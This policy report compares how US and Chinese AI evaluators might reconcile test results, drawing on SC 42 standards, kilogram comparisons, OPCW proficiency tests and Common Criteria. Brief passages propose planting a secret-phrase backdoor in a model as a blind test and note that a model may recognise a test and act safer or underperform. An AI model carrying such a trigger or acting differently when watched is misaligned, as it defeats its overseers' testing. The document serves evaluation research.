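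The study also shows that results can rarely be checked against a second source, since only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for chance, which may explain some of these differences. Still, the findings suggest that the disagreement over DeepSeek-R1-0528 was fairly ordinary, and that similar disagreements usually go unnoticed because no one repeats the test.

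### How far the Network has got

The Network's guidance includes a glossary of shared terms. In particular exercises, the institutes have also shared methods, using the same questions, code and marking instructions. The guidance alone does not ensure shared methods, because two evaluators can follow all of it and still choose different prompts and limits.

Neither the network's consensus nor its guidance commits any member to act on another member's result without retesting. In 2024 the members listed the interpretation of tests among their priorities, but the guidance they finished in 2026 does not cover it. Even close allies have so far found it easier to agree on how to run a test than on how a government should respond to a score.

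### Should Chinese evaluators take part?

The American government has come closest to stating a case against Chinese membership of the Network. CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST doesn't name China, but a member with that aim would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese institute. The British account of the same consensus refers to trust and shared understanding instead, so other members may be more open to Chinese membership.

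There is also a practical objection to including China. If members share jailbreak methods because they trust one another to handle them safely, they may stop once a rival joins. Knowing how to get the best performance out of a model on hacking tasks helps attackers as well as testers. Chinese evaluators might also have to follow their government's rules on political content when they judge answers, which would make disagreements between annotators even harder to settle.

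The Network has run tests in Mandarin twice and in Cantonese once without an institute from China. Chinese evaluators could catch mistranslations and explain which requests are illegal or offensive in China. Chinese evaluators also test American models, and the American and British institutes test Chinese ones, so both sides would benefit from knowing why their scores differ.

Keeping them out also protects less than it might seem, because the guidance, the questions from the multilingual exercise and the two models it tested are all public. A laboratory in Shanghai could rerun that exercise without asking anyone, but it could not join the discussions in which the institutes compare logs and look for mistakes, which were the most useful part of the pilot.

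The Network could invite a Chinese laboratory to join a repeat of the pilot as a guest, using an open-weight model and public questions, with full exchange of logs. Members would not share their jailbreaks or private hacking tasks. The exercise would reveal little about dangerous abilities. The pilot also revealed little about them, but it found two causes of disagreement that could affect far more sensitive tests.

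The United States might refuse to take part. The other members have already run two exercises without it and could presumably run another, but the results would not explain why American and Chinese scores differ.

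## ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: the AI standards committee where both countries vote

China is outside the Network, but China and the United States both vote in SC 42, which writes international AI standards. SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC on information technology. It is drafting guidance on testing generative AI, and the proposal for that guidance cites the Network's joint exercises. Some of what the Network learned may therefore reach Chinese evaluators through SC 42.

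### Who speaks for each country

Each country has one vote, which its national body casts. The American body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also runs SC 42's secretariat. NIST can send experts and comment on drafts, but it can't vote. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 NIST briefing, describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many". But NIST coordinates other federal agencies' positions, so it probably has more influence than most stakeholders.

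The Standardization Administration holds China's vote. A domestic "mirror committee" prepares the country's positions and supplies its experts. For SC 42, that committee is SAC/TC28/SC42, not TC260. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the China Electronics Standardization Institute provides the committee's secretariat, and the industry ministry issues its main guiding document. The committee also drafted a 2025 national standard on metrics and methods for evaluating large models.

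TC260 mirrors SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, as *SC 27 Meetings in Wuhan, China* notes (Fumy and Humphreys, 2018). Fumy and Humphreys were SC 27 officers at the time. NIST also works in SC 27, including on a standard for the security of AI systems. SESEC reported that SC 27's chairman gave a talk at TC260's meetings in Kunming in September 2025, and that more than 30 foreign experts, some of them American, took part.

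A channel between TC260 and NIST would therefore fit more easily into SC 27 than SC 42, at least for work on protecting AI systems from attack. The electronics institute is NIST's natural counterpart for methods of measuring what a model can do. It also helped organise the Kunming meetings and is listed first among the drafters of TC260's content test, so it could keep the two Chinese committees in touch.

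### From proposal to publication

An international standard normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote for 12 weeks on whether to start, with an outline and usually a proposed editor | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and five willing to supply experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No formal vote |
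| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the experts revise | Consensus |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies can vote and comment | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | A last vote, often skipped if the enquiry draft needed no technical changes | Same as for the enquiry draft |

Abstentions don't count. SC 42 also publishes technical specifications, which suit subjects that are still changing. These skip the enquiry stage and need approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote on the final draft.

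The *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) records a vote on whether to launch a proposal for managing the risks of generative AI, with 23 for, 6 against and 11 abstentions. Abstentions don't count, so 79% voted in favour. Proposals need a two-thirds majority, so ten of the 29 counted votes would have been enough to block this one. To do that, the United States or China would have needed nine other countries to vote against it too.

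Projects usually have 18, 24 or 36 months to finish. Many need longer, partly because the experts have other jobs. Filip, who chaired the working group on trustworthiness, reports that one project had to cancel two meetings because nobody had contributed anything. His group had held 41 teleconferences in the previous six months.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), a technical specification with the number 42119-2, shows where the time goes:

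| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2022 | ISO and IEC register the project |
| 11 October 2024 | SC 42 makes it part of a new series on testing AI |
| 23 December 2024 | Ballot on the committee draft begins |
| 26 May 2025 | Final draft comes out |
| 5 August 2025 | Preparation for publication begins |
| 3 November 2025 | Publication |

The 34-page document took 44 months to produce, and ChatGPT came out nine months after the project began. Most of the delay came while the experts were drafting. National bodies didn't start voting on the text until month 34, and the remaining stages took less than a year.

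### What SC 42 has written about testing

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and is a management standard for any organisation that provides or uses AI products. An auditor checks, for instance, whether a company has put someone in charge of AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and keeps records. The standard doesn't involve testing models, so two companies with the same certificate could release models with very different hacking abilities.

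The 42119 series is closer to the subject. Part 2 explains how to apply existing international standards for software testing to AI. Testers first list what could go wrong with a system and then choose tests to match, such as checks on the quality of its data or the robustness of its model. The other parts with a known subject were still drafts when last reported:

- Part 3 is about verification and validation: whether a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. It reached a second final draft in February 2026.
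- Part 7 gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The project began in April 2025.
- Part 8 covers generative AI systems that take text and produce text. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft.

Singapore, a member of the Network, proposed Part 8. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, describes current test methods as fragmented and aims to make results reproducible and comparable. Unlike TC260's content test, it excludes specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. So the standard, like NIST AI 800-2, would give laboratories a common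 way to describe their tests but not a common test.

None of this work provides a test for dangerous capabilities. The Part 8 proposal mentions misuse, but the risks it lists are invented facts, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. An institute could use Part 7 to plan a red-teaming exercise on biological weapons, but it would have to supply the tasks itself and decide which results were alarming. SC 42 does not appear to have published or started work on a standard that provides such tasks and criteria.

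AI companies have gone further on their own. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The companies name particular dangers and set capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards. The standards are more abstract, and their drafters didn't have the most advanced AI in mind. The standards also rarely provide for testing by outsiders, which Ziosi and colleagues consider crucial.

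The standards are stronger on what a result means. They treat risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of a harm, and call for organisations to justify the level of risk they will accept. Companies often leave out this reasoning. Suppose two developers each call a model "high risk" for hacking, one because it solves 60% of a set of puzzles and the other because it broke into a simulated company network. Without an estimate of severity and likelihood, a foreign official can't tell whether the two labels mean the same thing. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the companies' thresholds with this kind of reasoning about risk.

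### What each government wants

Under the Biden administration, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) called for open, consensus-based standards that don't favour particular nations. It quoted an executive order's aim of promoting AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". NIST sorted possible topics into three groups. It considered terminology and testing methods urgent and ready for standards. Test datasets and certification needed more scientific work first, and techniques for explaining a model's decisions needed much more. NIST warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be "counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

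The tone has since changed. In the March 2026 briefing, NIST's computing laboratory describes its standards work as a way to ensure American leadership and combat "adversaries' growing influence". But it still uses the same three groups of topics, so the technical priorities have changed less than the politics.

NIST is also trying to speed up drafting with "zero drafts". It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested and writes a full draft, which then goes to a standards body through the usual procedure. NIST offered four topics and took up two, one of which is testing and evaluation. In March 2026 it was still turning the outlines into full text.

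In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says NIST wants to be able to adapt these standards for international bodies and so shape how agents develop worldwide. In December 2025 SESEC counted nine guidance documents on agents that China was preparing, covering topics such as how agents identify themselves, communicate and use tools. Chinese experts said these might later become national standards, perhaps mandatory ones. If American and Chinese agents use tools in different ways, evaluators may need two versions of the same test.

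China's industry ministry wanted the country to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. SESEC reports that more than 100 Chinese experts are registered with SC 42, and that they have led six published documents and are leading five more. In 2026, China's mirror committee plans to build closer ties with ANSI and European standards bodies, partly to create opportunities for Chinese products.

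An official from the electronics institute also told the December meeting that China used to borrow testing methods from abroad and is moving towards a "closed-loop" system, with chips, models and evaluation all developed at home. Chinese experts could still help write international standards, but Chinese laboratories would have less reason to use them.

### Rivalry and routine

An American organisation runs SC 42's secretariat, and one of the twelve convenors (group chairs) the committee thanked in October 2024 was Chinese. FDD's claim that Chinese entities "often dominate" international technical bodies therefore describes SC 42 poorly. By the end of 2025, though, Chinese experts chaired two of the committee's five main working groups, so their influence is growing. Kerry notes that representatives of EU countries hold most of the secretariat posts across ISO and IEC.

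*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records six requests to put new projects to a ballot. The American delegation objected to four, one with a Chinese editor and three with Indian editors. Britain also objected to four, including one with a Korean editor. China objected to none. SC 42 didn't record the reasons. Suspicion of China may have played a part in the American objection to the project with a Chinese editor, but it would hardly explain the other three.

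The United States lost all four votes. One was on a project to assess the reliability of AI systems, and NIST now lists that project among those it contributes to.

NIST also contributes to at least two projects under Chinese leadership. One concerns the risks of generative AI. The other concerns how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, which bears directly on comparing test results. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 dangerous requests and also blocks 50 of 900 harmless ones. It has judged 94% of the requests correctly, but only 64% of those it blocked were dangerous. One laboratory could report 94% and another 64% for the same filter, and readers could see from a shared definition of each measure that the two figures don't conflict.

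Filip's group draws on contributions from both countries. It used NIST's risk framework to look for topics that SC 42 had missed. Its project on human oversight, which has a Japanese editor, builds on a 2024 specification for keeping automated AI systems controllable, which had a Chinese editor.

Similar disputes arise in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that delegates from Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of a subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair. A small group of experts will try to clarify the scope. The account comes from a Chinese source and reads like a list of achievements, but the dispute seems ordinary.

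There is plenty of evidence that American and Chinese experts can work on the same text, but they have done so on definitions, metrics and general guidance, where neither country gives away much. We can't infer from SC 42's record how they would behave if somebody proposed a standard for testing whether a model can break into a power grid.

A country may help write a standard without fully adopting it. A 2025 Chinese standard on assessing how well organisations manage AI risks follows the description of risk management in ISO/IEC 23894, an SC 42 standard, but adds its own grades and requirements. NIST has published a crosswalk between its risk framework and the same international standard. American and Chinese officials could therefore use ISO/IEC 23894 as a common reference for terms when they discuss the steps of risk management, but they would still have no common way to grade a model.

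### Can a committee keep up?

SC 42 took 44 months to develop Part 2. Shanghai AI Laboratory revised its tests within seven months, and at that pace could have revised them six times while Part 2 was in development. Galvez (2026) reports in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* that officials at the Singapore meeting also worried that standards take too long to develop, and called for work on them to start earlier.

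Defenders of the process reply that committees should standardise terms, reporting formats and test procedures, which last longer than benchmarks, and leave benchmarks alone. Part 2 offers some support for this. It takes many of its definitions from a 2022 standard on AI terminology and its general procedure from older standards for testing software, and neither became useless when chatbots arrived. Terms can still go out of date, though, and SC 42 had to start an amendment on generative AI to the same terminology standard. It plans a full review of that standard before 2027.

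Test procedures are harder to standardize. A rule that limits a model to 30 messages would have looked reasonable in 2025, but it would be a bad rule for a model that keeps improving at 100 million tokens per attempt. A standard without numbers will last longer, but it does less to make scores comparable. Reporting formats largely avoid this problem because the form can stay the same while the values change from year to year. A standard form could require every laboratory to state the model version, the limits on messages and tokens, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

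Reporting formats therefore seem the best use of SC 42 for evaluation, and the committee could probably write one faster than it wrote Part 2. If a nearly finished zero draft had cut the first 34 months to ten, Part 2 would have taken about 20 months. Saving that time depends on other countries accepting the text as a starting point. Chinese delegates might be as wary of a draft from NIST as Americans would be of one from TC260, and then the arguments would move to the later stages.

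Delay also gives countries time to develop differing national standards. In December 2025 the Chinese mirror committee discussed a national standard on the risks of generative AI, based on the framework of the Chinese-led project in SC 42. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also work on the SC 42 text. One of them said the international specifications were unlikely to suit China without substantial changes, and many of the experts present wanted to publish the national standard before SC 42 finished the international one.

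## Measurement institutes and chemical laboratories: how agreement is shown

NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology (NIM) already recognise each other's measurements of physical quantities such as mass. They do so under a 1999 arrangement among the world's measurement institutes, which take part in joint tests to show that their results agree. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) authorises laboratories in both countries to analyse its samples, after testing the laboratories on samples whose contents they don't know. Both schemes go further than the AI evaluation network, whose joint tests have not committed any member to act on another's results.

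### The 1999 arrangement

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) oversees the world's system of units under the Metre Convention, an 1875 treaty. Its *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999) sets out an arrangement for national institutes to recognise each other's standards and certificates. Institutes from 38 countries signed it in October 1999. By January 2021 it covered 63 member states and 39 associates, according to *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page by the Japanese research institute AIST.

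If a Chinese factory checks its scales against weights that NIM has calibrated, its American customer needs to know whether NIM's kilogram is the same as NIST's. The arrangement addresses this in two parts. Under the first, the institutes recognise how closely their national measurement standards agree. Under the second, they recognise each other's calibration certificates. An institute can choose to join only the first part.

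The evidence for the first part comes from key comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same thing. Specialist committees choose a limited number of these to check the main techniques in each field. The organisers combine the results into a reference value. An institute's degree of equivalence is its deviation from that value, together with the uncertainty of the deviation. Most institutes don't take part in the worldwide comparisons, but they can join regional ones. Some institutes take part in both, which links the regional results to the worldwide reference value.

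To support its certificates, an institute also needs a system for controlling the quality of its work. It then declares what it can measure and how precisely. Experts from its regional organisation review each claim and may visit the laboratory. A joint committee of all the regions then examines the claim before it goes into a public database. By 2016 the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 declared capabilities, according to the Working Group on the CIPM MRA's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016).

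The directors of the institutes sign the arrangement with their governments' approval, but it is not a treaty and creates no obligations in national or international law. It doesn't bind other agencies, so an American regulator could still refuse a Chinese certificate. Each institute remains solely responsible for its own measurements. These limits probably made the arrangement easier to sign.

CIPM describes the purpose of its mutual recognition arrangement as extending confidence that already existed. At first, the measurement institutes relied on comparisons going back to about 1988. AI evaluators have no similar record of comparisons.

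### Two kilograms compared

The kilogram used to be the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Since May 2019 it has been defined by the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so any institute with a good enough experiment can produce its own kilogram. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports how well ten of these experiments agreed.

To take part, an institute needed a standard uncertainty below 200 micrograms (millionths of a gram) and a peer-reviewed paper about its experiment. NIST used a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. NIM used a variant called a joule balance. Three other institutes used spheres of very pure silicon, whose mass they calculated from the size and structure of the crystal.

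Most of the institutes measured two one-kilogram standards in their own laboratories, and the rest measured one. They then sent the standards to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, where staff compared them with one another in March and April 2025. The institutes checked their standards before and after the trip, in case the mass had changed on the way.

| Institute | Deviation from the reference value | Expanded uncertainty of the deviation |
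|---|---|---|
| NIST | −4.3 micrograms | 23.6 micrograms |
| NIM | −21.5 micrograms | 57.2 micrograms |

Expanded uncertainty is the margin around a result that should contain the true value with high probability, here about 95%. Each deviation is smaller than its margin, so both institutes' results agree with the reference value.

The NIM figure leaves out one of its two standards. The results for the two differed by 195 micrograms, far more than their uncertainties could explain. The organisers asked NIM to check its figures, but it found no errors. The mass may have changed after NIM measured it in the joule balance. NIM and the organisers agreed to withdraw the standard from the calculation.

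Stock and colleagues discarded a result after seeing it, and a sceptic could object that they did so because it was inconvenient. They print the discarded figure and admit that they found no clear reason for it, so readers can judge for themselves. An AI laboratory that drops a strange run could do the same.

Comparisons can also help institutes find their own mistakes. In 2021 the German and Canadian results differed by 50 micrograms. The German institute later found that its software had underestimated the layer of oxygen on its silicon spheres, which had probably affected its 2019 and 2021 results. Correcting the error raised its values by about 15 micrograms, and in the newest comparison the gap had fallen to 28 micrograms.

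Politics didn't stop a Taiwanese laboratory from taking part, under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China's NIM. The organisers published its result but left it out of the reference value, which is calculated only from members' results.

Even so, the institutes don't yet base their calibrations on their own experiments. In 2017 measurements of the Planck constant were inconsistent, with some pairs as much as four standard uncertainties apart. A committee of specialists therefore asked every institute with such an experiment to use an agreed "consensus value" until the results were closer (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). The committee updates this value after each comparison and normally limits the change to 5 micrograms. In 2026 the average of the three comparisons would have changed the value by 7.9 micrograms, so the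 committee applied the limit. The consensus value lets the institutes keep working with a common kilogram while they look for the causes of their disagreement.

### A score for agreement

Calibration laboratories often judge whether two results agree with a score that this report calls E:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard uncertainty. A score of 1 or less counts as agreement. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, notes that the denominator corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%. Two laboratories with no real difference should therefore score above 1 only about one time in twenty.

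NIST and NIM have taken part in all three kilogram comparisons since 2019. Their scores follow from the results that Stock and Davidson list:

| Comparison | Gap between NIST and NIM | Combined expanded uncertainty | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.0 micrograms | 106 micrograms | 0.11 |
| 2021 | 17.8 micrograms | 97 micrograms | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 17.2 micrograms | 65 micrograms | 0.27 |

The score more than doubled, although the gap grew by only 5 micrograms. Most of the increase came from smaller uncertainties in better experiments. A low score can therefore mean either that two results are close or that neither laboratory measured very precisely.

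The same thing can happen in AI evaluation. Suppose two laboratories each test the same open-weight model on 500 questions drawn independently from one large pool. The model scores 62% in one and 70% in the other. The expanded uncertainty of a score p on n questions is 2√(p(1−p)/n), or about 4.3 and 4.1 percentage points here. E is the 8-point difference divided by the combined uncertainty of 6.0 points, or about 1.34, so the laboratories disagree and should look for a difference in their methods.

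Suppose the laboratories had used only 100 questions each and got the same percentages. The uncertainties would rise to 9.7 and 9.2 points, and E would fall to about 0.60. The laboratories would then "agree", but only because the test was too imprecise to show the difference. With these scores, the same would happen on any test with fewer than about 280 questions per laboratory.

A laboratory could avoid an embarrassing disagreement by running a small test, because a large uncertainty makes differences between results harder to detect. The kilogram comparison guards against this by setting a maximum uncertainty for participants. AI laboratories could similarly agree on a minimum number of questions.

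They could also decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and claim agreement only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap fell within that limit. With a limit of 5 points, neither test would show agreement, because the first has a gap of 8 points, give or take 6, and the second a gap of 8, give or take 13. Even if both laboratories got exactly 66%, each would need about 720 questions to show that they agreed to within 5 points. Few tests of hacking ability have that many tasks.

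E also depends on laboratories reporting their uncertainties accurately, and AI evaluators seem to understate theirs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If that were true of both laboratories with 500 questions, the correct E would be between 0.5 and 0.8, and their results would agree.

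Counting related questions as independent understates the uncertainty. If the 500 questions were 50 questions each worded ten ways, the model might get all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong. The test would then be about as informative as one with 50 questions.

### When both laboratories use the same questions

Laboratories that compare their results usually run the same benchmark, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and can't explain a gap between them. The formula for E still includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, once for each laboratory, which makes the gap look less significant than it is.

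The remedy is a paired analysis, which compares the two laboratories' results question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model in two laboratories:

variance of the gap = variance of score 1 + variance of score 2 − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two sets of results rise and fall together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired method wherever it is feasible. The method helps most when the same questions are easy or hard for both sides, which is very likely if both run the same model.

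Suppose that both laboratories in the example had used the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | Solved in laboratory B | Not solved in laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in laboratory A | 60 | 2 |
| Not solved in laboratory A | 10 | 28 |

The scores are still 62% and 70%, but the laboratories differ on only 12 questions. If n is the number of questions, s is the share on which the laboratories differ and d is the gap between their scores, the expanded uncertainty of the gap is 2√((s − d²)/n), or 6.7 points. The gap of 8 points is about 1.2 times this uncertainty, so the laboratories disagree. With independent questions, the same two scores gave a ratio of 0.60.

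The laboratories can also use the table to go straight to the transcripts for the 12 questions and find out, for example, whether laboratory A cut the model off before it finished.

The Shanghai and CAISI scores for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on Cybench differ by about half the expanded uncertainty of the gap (E of about 0.5) if the puzzles are treated as independent samples. A paired analysis would need CAISI's results for each puzzle, which are unpublished. The gap would be clearest if the model solved every puzzle at CAISI that it had solved in Shanghai, plus about four more. Even then, E would be about 1.1, so forty puzzles are barely enough to show a difference of this size.

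### Blind tests for chemical weapons laboratories

The kilogram comparison is about agreement on a number. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, more often needs to know whether a particular substance is present in a sample. Its inspectors take samples at chemical plants or at the scene of an alleged attack, and the OPCW can send them to "designated" laboratories in its member states. A mistake could lead to a false accusation or let a real attack go unnoticed.

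Laboratories take proficiency tests to earn and keep this status, and the organiser of each test knows the right answer. The OPCW runs the tests with two laboratories, one that prepares the samples and another that helps evaluate the reports. For the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean military laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped with the evaluation.

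Each participant receives six samples and has 15 days to analyse them and report, according to conference slides by Atas. Participants aren't told which chemicals the organisers have added, and some may be missing from the databases that chemists normally search. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Dstl, the British defence laboratory, describes working weekends and long hours to finish in time.

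The organisers added seven chemicals in the 58th test. OPCW (2026) gives the ratings of the 25 regular participants:

| Rating | Result | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals, with sufficient data | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | More chemicals found than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

A chemical counts only if the laboratory provides enough data to prove it was there. A Hungarian laboratory correctly reported all seven chemicals but didn't have enough data for any of them, so it got a D. According to Atas, a laboratory fails outright if it reports a chemical that isn't there or sends its report late. In the 51st test, one laboratory missed the deadline and participants reported seven false positives in total (OPCW, 2022).

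Participants see a preliminary evaluation, discuss it with the organisers and have two weeks to comment. A laboratory that made a mistake then has to explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives the rules for designation. A laboratory needs accreditation for this kind of analysis and must have taken at least three of the last five tests. Its last three results must be three A's, or two A's and a B. Once designated, it normally has to take at least one test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

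In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under suspension. China and the United States have two each. The Chinese laboratories belong to the Research Institute of Chemical Defence and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The American ones are an army laboratory and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also does nuclear weapons research. Both Chinese laboratories and Livermore found all seven chemicals in the 58th test. Since 2023, the Chinese laboratories have had only A's and Livermore has had one B.

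The list of ratings doesn't show which four laboratories are suspended, but only four fall short of the required grades, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. Laboratories in Russia and Iran have had straight A's and keep their designation. A country's alliances don't seem to affect its laboratories' results.

Passing a test shows that a laboratory is competent, but it doesn't prove that the laboratory will be honest about a real sample. It also shows only what the staff can do when they know they are being tested. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise* describes another difference between official tests and real samples. In the official tests at that time, the laboratory knew which container in each pair was the blank, while real samples came in sets of three unidentified containers containing the sample, a control and a blank. Livermore's chemists ran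 their own exercise to practise reporting under the more realistic conditions.

The OPCW publishes its laboratories' names and test ratings but, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, doesn't reveal which of them worked on a particular case. Outsiders can therefore check a laboratory's general record, but they can't see who analysed a disputed sample.

### What AI laboratories could borrow

An open-weight model would be a better travelling standard than a metal weight because anyone can copy its files exactly, while a weight can gain or lose mass in transit. Laboratories would still need to run the model with the same numerical precision and software settings, since a compressed copy may behave differently from the original.

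The institutes in the kilogram comparison were also free to use different methods. NIST, NIM and the laboratories with silicon spheres ran different experiments and compared only the results. This suggests that two countries might accept each other's AI test results without first agreeing on every prompt and message limit, if their laboratories got similar scores for the same reference models. But agreement on a few models wouldn't guarantee agreement on the next one, because changing the settings can affect one model much more than another.

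An organiser could adapt the OPCW's blind tests too, starting with several copies of an open-weight model. It might train one to solve an unusual puzzle, train another to drop its safeguards when given a secret phrase, and leave a third unchanged. Laboratories in several countries would receive the files without knowing which was which, and have two weeks to report what they found. As in the chemical tests, they would have to support each finding, in this case with transcripts. They would lose marks for anything they missed and fail for reporting a flaw that wasn't there.

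Researchers have already tried parts of this on a smaller scale. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that includes positive controls, where a real effect is known to exist. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no change.

An exercise of this kind would avoid most of the security problems in sharing hacking tests, because the planted ability could be harmless. It would show whether a laboratory is good at finding hidden abilities, which matters because a low score in a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The main weakness is that planted abilities may be easier to find than those a model develops in ordinary training, so a laboratory could become good at finding the planted ones and still miss a dangerous one.

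Governments would also need an organiser that both sides trust. The measurement institutes have the BIPM and the chemical laboratories have the OPCW, both set up by treaty. AI has no equivalent that includes both China and the United States.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A kilogram has a definition that doesn't depend on any laboratory's experiment. When Kibble balances and silicon spheres give almost the same result, this is good evidence that they are all close to the correct value, since such different methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. "Hacking ability" has no such definition or unit. Two laboratories can agree exactly on a model's Cybench score and still not know whether the model could break into a real network.

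*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west" in which results are often impossible to compare, and calls for a general theory of measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests are often poor measures of abstract concepts such as deception, and that their results may not apply outside the test.

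A measurement can be useful without a unit. Engineers measure the hardness of steel by pressing a standard point into it with a standard force. The result depends on the procedure, but laboratories can agree on it, and buyers have learned from experience what hardness they need for a given job. AI evaluators could also define a score by its procedure, but they would need to specify the procedure much more precisely than they do now. They have also had little time to learn which scores come before real harm.

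Another difference is that AI models change quickly. The institutes began measuring for the latest kilogram comparison in 2024 and finished the report in December 2025, and the kilogram did not change in that time. Developers replace their models several times over a similar period, so a database of agreed scores for particular models would soon be mostly out of date. The OPCW's approach suits AI better in this respect, because it certifies laboratories and gives them new samples every time.

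Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. The OPCW names all seven chemicals in its published report, but that won't make thiodiglycol any harder to detect next time. Sharing AI test questions is riskier, but laboratories have to share them to do a paired analysis.

The leak matters less if the only purpose is to compare laboratories. Two laboratories running the same copy of an open-weight model should get similar scores even if it has memorised half the answers, though they couldn't treat those scores as a measure of its ability. They could avoid the problem by writing new questions after the developer has released the weights, since that copy can't have trained on them.

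The last difference, which has no counterpart in physics or chemistry, is that a model might recognise a test and act more safely, or do worse, than it would in ordinary use. Blind samples don't prevent this, because they hide information from the laboratory, not from the model. If both laboratories' tests looked equally artificial, the model's behaviour could distort both results in the same way, and the laboratories would get an excellent agreement score. If only one test looked artificial, the scores might differ, and the more realistic test could seem to be the wrong one.

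## Common Criteria: mutual recognition of security evaluations

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls and smart cards. The governments of 36 countries have agreed to accept certificates based on it, but since 2014 the agreement has required this only for fairly basic evaluations and for products that meet jointly written requirements. China has adopted the same text as a national standard but has not joined the agreement. Security evaluation is closer to testing AI for dangerous abilities than the other older fields in which countries rely on each other's technical work, because its evaluators look for weaknesses that an attacker could use.

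### Paying for the same evaluation again

Without mutual recognition, a company that sells firewalls to several governments may have to pay for a security evaluation in each country. According to a leaked embassy cable (WikiLeaks, 2008), an American official cited government estimates that certification testing takes 4 to 24 months and costs $80,000 to $350,000. At the upper figure, five evaluations would cost $1.75 million. If the five governments recognise one certificate, the company can spread the cost of a single evaluation over all its sales, as the evaluation company atsec (2012) points out.

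European officials approved a recognition agreement in November 1997. A wider group of governments ratified the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) in 1999.

### From a firewall to a certificate

A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. The maker of a particular firewall writes a security target, which describes what the firewall is supposed to resist and how. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and determines how much evidence the maker has to supply, as Red Hat's *What is a Common Criteria Compliant System?* explains. ISO describes EAL1 as "functionally tested" and EAL2 as "structurally tested". A higher level means that evaluators have examined the firewall's security features more thoroughly, not necessarily that it has more of them.

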